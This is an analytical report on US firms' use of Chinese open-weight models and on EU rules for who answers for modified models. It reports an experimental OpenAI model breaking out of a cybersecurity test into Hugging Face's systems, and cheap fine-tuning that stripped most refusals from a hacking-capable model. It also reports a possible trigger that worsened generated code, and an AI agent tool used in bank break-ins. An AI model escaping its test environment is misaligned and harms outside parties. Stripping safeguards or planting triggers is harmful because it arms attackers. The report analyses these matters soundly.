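All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Airbnb said that closed models offered limited flexibility. DoorDash also uses American models. Quartz (2026) reported that DoorDash's AI research lab wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the older Anthropic models it had relied on.

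The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones when customers pay per fragment of text through an API. This ratio doesn't measure Airbnb's savings, because Airbnb runs the weights itself and pays for computing instead. The committees did not calculate that cost.

The committees also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of its American traffic. The committees warn that this could "drastically understate" how widely companies use Chinese models, since OpenRouter's data doesn't include models that companies run on their own servers. The data does understate the total use of Chinese models. But it also omits companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the true share of Chinese models could be higher or lower than in OpenRouter's figures.

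The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A business that wants an American model whose weights it can hold therefore has to accept a weaker one.

### How far open-weight models are behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. A company that insists on an American open-weight model would therefore use one about three months further behind, which probably matters little for summarising support calls but more for a coding tool. The estimate leaves out models that developers have not released, so open-weight models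 are further behind the most advanced models than these figures show.

In testimony to the Select Committee, Mahmood cited an older estimate that suggests a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. The gap may have narrowed, but a three-year average and a single recent comparison aren't enough to establish that.

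Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The chairmen are more alarmed, and write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in this field. Their main evidence is an American developer's report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

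Five months is close to six or seven, especially given that different people made the estimates using different tests. On either figure, once a closed model with a given hacking ability appears, defenders have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a similar one.

### Whether anyone can trace derived models

The chairmen argue that a Chinese model is harder to remove than Chinese telecoms equipment. A company can find a radio on a mast, but a developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

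Composer 2 is their clearest example, and there are similar cases abroad. The Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, and the model's configuration files revealed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. The architecture described in such files is a useful clue even when the publisher has changed the model's name. Comparing the weights would be better evidence, because a developer could train new weights in a borrowed architecture.

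Other publishers are open about which models they have built on. Singapore's Sea-Lion project, which makes models for South-East Asian languages, built one on Qwen and included "Qwen" in the model's name.

The claim about tracing is well supported for published models, since nearly a third of the popular derived text models in Chen and colleagues' audit had no correct parent on record. Tracing is probably even harder for a product like Cursor, whose customers never receive the model file. But we can't work out from the known cases how many others there are, because the known cases exclude any model whose origin was successfully hidden.

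The chairmen write that each derived product carries the original model's "training and behavior". This claim is too strong, because fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour.

### What outsiders can check

The committees' claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | How far an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models in their services | The companies' own answers | Only partly, though the companies had little reason to exaggerate |
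| Anysphere built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model | Anysphere's technical report and press coverage | Fully |
| China's military wants to use some of the same model families | Chinese procurement records | In principle, by finding the tenders |
| Beijing promotes open models to make other countries dependent | Policy documents, subsidies and low prices | The documents are public, but the motive is an inference |
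| Ordinary tests may miss dangerous behaviour in Chinese models | Outside research on a few models | The research, yes; how far it applies to these companies, no |
| Whatever the classified annex contains | Secret | Not at all |

The military records are sound, but they are weak evidence of risk to American companies. In July, a tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees point out that major American companies use some of the same model families. But any army can download an open-weight model without altering the copy at Airbnb. If anything, the second project suggests that these models work without any connection to their developers.

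There is more evidence for the inference about Beijing's motives. The chairmen quote a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These documents show that officials want such influence, but Alibaba and Moonshot may publish their models for other reasons. A company with few foreign customers has an obvious commercial motive to give its product away.

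Classified evidence may justify more concern than the public evidence does, but readers can't know whether it does. A company deciding whether to use Qwen can't base its precautions on a threat nobody has described to it.

### Tests of the models' security

The US standards agency NIST found that Zhipu's newest model was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Zhipu had trained it to refuse harmful requests, but this offered little protection once the weights were public. According to the committees, modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

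These results matter to a bank that fears attack, because a criminal could download the model and make the same changes. They are much less relevant to DoorDash, because a model can be excellent at hacking and still sort customer complaints reliably. To find out whether a model is safe for the company that runs it, testers would need to check, for example, whether it writes insecure code, leaks customer data or follows instructions hidden in a customer's message.

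The committees cite one finding of this second kind. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This could be deliberate sabotage or a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics, and the difference in the code isn't enough to tell which. A company can test for it by giving the model the same programming tasks with and without the sensitive words, but only because the researchers have already found the trigger, since nobody can test every possible phrase.

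Uren finds the committees vague about specific risks, and objects that hard-to-detect security problems could exist in any AI system. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't mean every supplier is equally risky. A developer under pressure from a hostile government has more reason to plant a fault than one without such pressure, even if nobody has yet found such a fault.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

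The chairmen call a series of data thefts in South Korea an early warning. From late September 2026, someone broke into several financial companies there within days. The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks* lists seven companies that had data stolen, including Yegaram Savings Bank, with about 40,000 people affected, and Shinhan Bank, with about 25,000. The attacker avoided the banks' well-protected core systems and targeted other systems, such as a service that loan brokers used. Investigators found the same internet address in the records of all seven companies.

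At first, there was little evidence that AI was involved. A government official thought it "highly likely" that the attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that searches for weaknesses and uses the results of each step to plan the next. But Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

The security company CrowdStrike provided stronger evidence on 7 October. The attacker had left folders on two servers open to the public, exposing ARTEX's settings and logs of the attacker's conversations with AI models. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, a program for running coding agents. CrowdStrike judged that the attacks probably came from the ARTEX server.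 The link to DeepSeek's model is well supported, but it isn't clear how much of each break-in the model did by itself.

The attacker's identity is much less certain. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the person spoke Chinese and wanted money, partly because some of the prompts were in Chinese. The attacker also asked for help with a CV, but first gave a birth date that implied an age of 19 and later gave an age of 26, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against blaming China on the basis of the tool, since people anywhere can download and modify Chinese models.

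It is also unclear whether open weights made any difference. The attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller or a similar intermediary, in which case whoever hosted it could have monitored or blocked the requests. Grok is a closed American model, and ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic (The Korea Times, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026). Publishing a model's weights does let any intermediary offer it without safeguards, but to show that this happened here, investigators would have to identify the host and find out what it allowed.

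### Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model

In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI has admitted. Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to help it investigate. They refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

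A filter that examines only the request has trouble with such a case, because an attacker and a victim may both ask how a piece of malicious code works. Developers can solve part of the problem by checking who the customer is. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies already offer special access for research on defence, though access is much harder to get for academics who study attacks. A company that hasn't arranged access in advance may not have time to get it during a break-in.

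A victim that runs a model on its own machines also avoids sending evidence to an outside supplier. Malicious code and server records can contain passwords or customer data, and in this case one of the obvious American suppliers was the company whose model had caused the attack.

This was one incident at a company whose business depends on open models. It shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but not how often they do or how much time defenders lose. Similarly, nobody knows whether the attacker in the Korean case would have failed without DeepSeek's model.

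### Who makes the model and who runs it

The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends less on who made a model than on "who owns and operates" the server it runs on, Semafor reports. This is largely right for data. Airbnb's customers send their messages to a Qwen model running in the United States, and Alibaba does not receive them. The committees agree that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

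Moving a model from a server in Hangzhou to one in California doesn't change its weights, so if its developer trained it to write insecure code under certain conditions, it will still do so. Companies have to deal with that risk by limiting what the model can do.

DoorDash described several such precautions to the committees. It checks the digital fingerprint of each model file and accepts only secure file formats, because loading some other formats can run hidden code. Neither measure would detect a fault that the original developer trained into the weights. DoorDash also treats everything the model produces as untrusted, including any action it proposes. This is more useful against hidden faults, because a separate check can stop a bad refund or a suspicious command whatever its cause. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the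 whole system around a model, including the model's permissions.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that most companies will always neglect security to save money. DoorDash is a counterexample if it does what it told the committees, but a large company answering a congressional investigation is not typical.

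Such precautions do little to reduce dependence, which is a separate problem. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese AI would give Beijing leverage and spread security weaknesses even if no official acted. The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the companies' cheap equipment despite warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

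Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. In this respect, Airbnb is safer than customers of a hosted model, such as those who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Airbnb may come to rely on better, future versions. The chairmen write that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, companies could keep their existing models while competitors moved on to better ones.

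DoorDash's estimates suggest that switching AI models would usually be quicker than replacing Huawei's equipment. The company could switch almost at once for most uses, and even the hardest would take only months. Other companies may have tied their products more closely to one model, and the estimate assumes that a good replacement exists. Chinese industry experts told the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), that the investigation was politically motivated and that such pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The claim about costs is plausible, given the committees' own findings on prices.

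Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would stop malicious users elsewhere from getting comparable models. As a remedy, the chairmen prefer to support better American open-weight models, and Uren also favours this. It would reduce dependence on China and perhaps the risk of deliberate faults, but criminals could still remove the safeguards, since they can modify an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

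It also wouldn't help people who don't know which model they are using. Airbnb chose Qwen, so it can test the model, restrict it and plan to replace it. Cursor's customers didn't choose or run Kimi, and as long as Anysphere didn't disclose that it was using the model, they had no reason to look for faults that other Kimi users might have reported.

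## Legal analysis of who answers for a modified model

Northgate, the hospital, the enthusiast and the firm all contributed to the model behind the medicines app. European law has separate rules for who had to document and test the model beforehand and who must pay if it harms a patient.

The EU's AI Act places most duties concerning a model on its provider, meaning whoever develops the model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who changes another provider's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

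### The one-third rule

The guidelines cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission includes any model that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause, and the Act presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

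The Commission judges whether a modification is significant mainly by whether it used more than a third of the computing operations that went into training the original model.

Suppose Heron has 70 billion weights and Northgate trained it on 14.3 trillion text fragments. At six operations per weight per fragment, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. If the hospital in Tallinn used 10²⁰ operations to fine-tune Heron, it used one 20,000th of the threshold amount. It trained on roughly 240 million fragments and would have needed nearly 5 trillion to reach the threshold.

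If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. If Northgate kept its figure secret and the hospital could not estimate it, the hospital's threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²², a sixtieth of its previous value but still far above the computing the hospital used.

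The rule applies only to organisations other than the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, Heron legally remains the same model however much Northgate itself retrains it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission decides case by case who modified it, partly by considering who controls the weights.

It is less clear whether a small but dangerous change could make someone a provider. The guidelines call the one-third figure only an indication, so such a change might count. But the European Commission writes in its published FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

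### Duties and enforcement

A modifier that becomes a provider must document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative. These duties cover only the modification, so the hospital would have to describe its clinical notes but not the text that Northgate used. A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

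None of these duties expressly requires anyone to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that modifies such a model enough to count as a provider takes on all of these duties and must notify the Commission. Heron was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so a company that retrained it heavily would mainly have to complete paperwork, unless the combined training passed 10²⁵.

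Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market, although a recall would not reach downloaded copies. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

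The medicines app is an AI system rather than a model, and the Act has separate duties for systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that, under the same amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone oversees a system when one provider developed both the system and its model. The medicines app doesn't meet that condition, so national authorities would normally supervise it. One office may therefore be responsible for Heron and another for the app, with Heron-Med and Heron-Mix in between.

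### Fine-tunes, merges and students

The table applies the compute test to several ways of reusing Heron.

| What somebody does | Operations counted | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital fine-tunes Heron | 10²⁰ | Not a provider of the model |
| The enthusiast merges two of its descendants | Almost none | Not a provider of the model |
| The firm quantises the merged model | Almost none | Not a provider of the model |
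| A company trains Heron on another 7 trillion fragments | 3 × 10²⁴ | Provider, for its own changes |
| A company trains a new student from scratch on Heron's answers | 5 × 10²³, but none of it modifies Heron | Provider of a new model |

The result for merging is slightly uncertain because the guidelines don't specify whether the second parent's training counts as part of the modification. When someone makes a model by combining weights, the Commission includes the training behind all of those weights in the new model's total, but it uses that total to decide whether the model has systemic risk. The uncertainty doesn't affect Heron-Mix, whose parents had only light fine-tuning, but it would matter to someone who merged two descendants that had each received another 3 × 10²⁴ operations of training.

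The enthusiast may also escape the rule because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. Posting a merge as a hobby may not be a commercial activity.

A distilled student is a separate model, not a modified version of its teacher. A company that trains the student from scratch is the provider of a new model, provided the student is general-purpose. If the company starts from somebody else's open-weight model, the Commission's test would compare the compute used for the extra training with the compute used to train the original, and most distillation of this kind would use far less than a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg take a stricter view in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, arguing that distillation generally creates a new model, especially when a different company made the teacher, because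 the student may have different risks.

The Commission's way of counting computing also favours distillation. When assessing whether a student model poses systemic risk, its developer must count the computing that produced any private training answers, including discarded ones, but not the computing that trained the teacher. A student could therefore come close to the abilities of a systemic-risk teacher while staying below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. Hacker and Holweg would presume that such a student has its teacher's capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

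### Effort and effect

The one-third rule measures how much work went into a modification, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Some models lose many of their refusals after little or no further training. Removing them from Zhipu's newest model cost a few thousand dollars, surely far less than a third of what the model cost to train. Conversely, a company that spent months improving Heron's Estonian, with many refusals among the training examples, could become a provider even though its changes made the model safer.

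The Commission justifies the threshold for systemic-risk models partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including those that deliberately remove refusals. If so, original providers ought to test what happens when people fine-tune their models for harm, which few report doing.

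### Who answers below the line

If the hospital is not the provider of Heron-Med, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep the model's documentation up to date, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The firm's lawyers think the duty implicitly stays with the original provider, even if it had no part in the change. On that reading, Northgate would have to document a model it may not know about, because the Act doesn't require the hospital to tell Northgate what it did.

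Lawyers also disagree about whether it matters whose name is on the model. Orrick suggests that a modifier may become the provider by releasing the modified model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems, and would apply it even to an unmodified model. In their example, a business called Prompt Company becomes a provider if it calls its model PromptCompany-GPT, but not if it chooses an invented name like UnicornGPT. *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, treats a company that puts a lightly fine-tuned model into its own-brand chatbot as the provider of the chatbot only. The naming question could decide who answers for a product like Anysphere's Composer 2, unless the company's extra training of Kimi was enough to make it the provider anyway.

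Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total of their own training across successive changes, in case the Commission adds it up. The guidelines contain no method for adding up training by different organisations. If four companies in turn each trained Heron with another 10²⁴ operations, together they would add two thirds of the original amount, but none would reach 2 × 10²⁴.

An earlier draft partly dealt with this. According to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined training total above 10²⁵ operations for the first time. The final rules for modifiers omit this test. A company can therefore add 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ and stay below a third of the original amount, although the Act presumes systemic risk at the new total of 1.1 × 10²⁵.

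### Models made jointly or outside Europe

When several organisations make a model for a consortium that then puts it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. The European Commission decides this case by case. If the hospitals in Tallinn and Riga trained a model together, whichever coordinated the work would probably be the provider. Covenant-72B took enough computing to count as a general-purpose model, and Covenant AI would be the natural candidate for its provider because it organised the training and published the weights. The provider would be harder to identify if a participant published its own copy first, since the guidelines are written for projects where somebody is in charge.

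A hub doesn't become a provider by hosting a model. The organisation that developed and uploaded it does.

An upstream developer outside Europe can also shift its duties onto a company that uses its model. If the developer clearly prohibits distribution and use of the model in the EU, and a company builds it into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. The company then has duties for the whole model, not just its own changes, and may know little about how the developer trained it.

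### The case for a threshold

The strongest argument for using compute to decide who counts as a provider is that companies can measure it. A company that modifies a model can estimate the number of operations from its hardware records or from the size of the model and the training data, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A small firm can find out in an afternoon that it isn't a provider. If every fine-tune made somebody a provider, hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face might need their own paperwork, much of it prepared by people without a lawyer.

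A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike. Training a model with ten times as many weights on the same amount of text takes ten times as many operations, so a fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

Hacker and Holweg add an economic argument for putting duties on the upstream developer, which can fix a problem more cheaply than a thousand companies that use its model. This is persuasive for a flaw in Heron, but less so for a flaw that came from the hospital's notes, which Northgate has never seen.

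The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the compute threshold, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on fine-tuning. This is plausible, given an estimate cited by Hacker and Holweg that OpenAI's o1 may have received 40% of its training compute after the initial stage. If so, an outside developer who did the same work on the initial model would have used two thirds as much compute as the original training, twice the one-third threshold.

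### Judging a model by its behaviour

The obvious alternative is to test how much the model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to do this for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. The views in the study are their own, but the European Commission (2025) says the collection it belongs to informed the guidelines.

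In the first method, testers rate the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability, such as language and logical reasoning. They then add up the differences:

d = Σ |Cᵢ − C′ᵢ|,

where Cᵢ is the original model's level in area i and C′ᵢ is the modified model's. If the levels go from (4, 5, 4, 6) to (4, 5, 5, 5.5), then d is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A regulator would treat the model as new if d exceeded some limit.

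The second method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the models agree 80% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A value of 1 means they always agree. The result depends heavily on the questions, so Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method for general-purpose models.

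However, the first method measures a model's abilities but not its inclinations, which is a serious weakness for safety. An uncensored copy of Heron that kept all its abilities would have a d of about zero and would not count as a new model, even though it answered every harmful request. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding measures of a model's inclinations but leave this for later work. A regulator could get much of the benefit by running a fixed set of harmful requests through the original and the modified model, as researchers already do.

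They set no limit for either measure because they consider that a policy choice. They also looked at cheaper substitutes for testing, including compute, cost and the amount of data, and concluded that someone must first find out how well each predicts a change in behaviour. To do this, they propose systematically varying one kind of modification on several models and measuring the results. A single figure is unlikely to suit every method, since training an adapter takes less compute than full fine-tuning, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The Commission chose its one-third threshold because it expects modifications of this size to cause significant change, not on the basis of such experiments.

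### Sharing the work

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a short risk review, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier would become a provider if either test indicated a major change. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, while fine-tuning on hate speech or altering the weights to remove refusals would not, even if it took little compute. They also want lighter duties for modifiers, between a provider's full obligations and none.

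In theory, this would catch most deliberate removal of safeguards, but it would be less effective against accidental removal. The hospital's notes were accurate and well meant, so a review of the data would probably have found nothing wrong, and the hospital would have discovered the problem only by testing Heron-Med.

Their proposal for shared testing may therefore be more useful. The upstream developer tests the base model and publishes the results, then the modifier runs the same tests on its own version and compares the results. To allow this comparison later, they suggest a voluntary public archive of unmodified models. If a developer had not deposited its model, the law could presume that a fault came from the original until the developer showed otherwise. That presumption would need new legislation.

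The scheme works best with one parent model and one child. With Heron-Mix, repeating the tests could show that the fault appeared at the merge, but if both parents passed, it wouldn't show whether the fault came from one parent, the other, or the combination itself.

### California and New York

American states have no equivalent of the one-third rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, that much computing itself, so a clinic that fine-tunes such a model has no duties under the law. The original developer must publish a new report if it releases a substantially modified version.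 SB 53 has no special rule for distilled models.

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to any model distilled from one of these at a computing cost above $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

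The June text shows that lawmakers can write a rule for student models without counting the teacher model's compute. Enforcing such a rule would be difficult because a regulator would have to prove that a developer trained on a particular model's answers. Even the American companies that accuse Chinese developers of doing this have shown outsiders little of their evidence. The rule would also not cover student models that are cheap to train, and the developers of those models may do the least testing.

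### China and the House committees

China regulates AI services more closely than model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes its rules for AI services hosted in the country as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies building a service on another company's model to use one registered with the government. This gives the authorities some control over the base model without requiring them to measure each change.

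The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing model weights, but so far it has let them publish even those of their most capable models. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and also for security and control. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension rather than a decision to support open models whatever the risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the authorities already watch the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to lead to one.

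A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, an AI companion app, of producing obscene material. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court blamed the developers and not the underlying model, because other parts of the app had led the model to produce the material. On that reasoning, the firm behind the medicines app would be responsible for its standing instructions but might have a defence if Heron-Mix gave the same advice without them.

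The two US House committees are more concerned with where a model comes from. The House Committee on Homeland Security lists their proposals under five headings, including building American alternatives, finding out which models are running and penalising illicit copying. The recommendations, which are not law, would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley reported.

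Such a ban would need its own rule for derived models. Composer 2 is an American company's product built on Chinese weights, and lawmakers would have to decide whether it counts as Chinese. If any Chinese ancestor makes a model Chinese, contractors will depend on records of a model's origins, which are often missing. If enough American retraining can stop a model from counting as Chinese, lawmakers will need a threshold like the EU's, and a hidden fault may still survive the retraining.

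### What a licence can require

An upstream provider can use a contract to get rights that the AI Act doesn't give it. Orrick recommends that providers require customers to report their modifications, supply documentation, allow audits and cover any fines that their changes cause. A provider can also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do, or state in the contract that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes the provider of that model.

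These terms suit a company with a few large customers. They are much harder to apply to an open-weight model that anyone can download, and a developer that uses them may lose its open-source exemption. The Commission does not exempt models whose licences forbid commercial use or redistribution, or require large users to get separate permission. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences require such permission. Their developers would therefore have to provide full documentation in Europe, even though people can download the models freely.

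As an exception, a licence can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. Northgate could probably forbid people to use Heron for weapons. It is less certain that Northgate could require every modifier to repeat its refusal tests, because the Commission also expects a free licence to let anyone alter the model without restrictions.

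Normally only the developer can enforce its licence. A patient who gets bad advice can't sue the firm for breaking Northgate's terms, and the Commission enforces the Act, not private licences. Northgate would have to find the breach, identify the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit was worth the cost. Its position is weaker against a later recipient who never saw the terms, which can happen when a publisher changes the licence label. Northgate could then try to rely on copyright, but it isn't clear that copyright protects weights, because a computer calculates them rather than a person writing them.

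A downstream company could complain to the AI Office if its supplier, Northgate, failed to provide the information the Act requires.

### Who pays for the harm

Compensation doesn't depend on whether the Commission would call someone a model provider. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, so it would cover a patient injured by a double dose. It would not cover defamation or discrimination.

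Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should have the same meaning here as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. Under their risk-based test, the hospital would then be liable if its fine-tuning had created a major risk. If a court used the Commission's one-third threshold instead, almost no fine-tuner would count as the manufacturer of a modified model. The firm would probably still be liable as the manufacturer of the app.

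National negligence law covers other harms and people, including modifiers who are not manufacturers. It generally requires each party to take reasonable precautions in proportion to its control over the system. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court held that Google had to act once it knew its search box was suggesting defamatory terms. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to people who fine-tune models. A hospital that learned that Heron-Med was giving dangerous answers would at least have to correct or withdraw its own copy, and perhaps warn those who had built on it.

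The extent of an upstream developer's responsibility for other people's changes is disputed. Hacker and Holweg would generally hold the developer responsible only if the unmodified model also produced the harmful output. But they note that manufacturers can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration or misuse. Developers of popular open-weight models can foresee that people will remove the models' refusals. A court could therefore expect developers to do more before publishing weights, although it would have to consider that no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning.

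To divide responsibility, Hacker and Holweg would run the same question through the original and modified models. If Heron, the original, also produced the advice to double the dose in a statistically significant share of tests, Northgate would be liable. If only the modified models did so, whoever modified them would be responsible. If the original and the modification both contributed, the patient could claim full compensation from either party.

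The injured patient may not be able to obtain this evidence. The revised directive helps by requiring companies to disclose evidence and by presuming a defect in some technically complex cases. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patient usually has to prove the fault, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposed law that would have helped. Even with a helpful court, experts can make the comparison only if somebody has kept all four versions of the model. If the hospital has deleted Heron-Med, the experts may be unable to tell the hospital's mistake from the enthusiast's.
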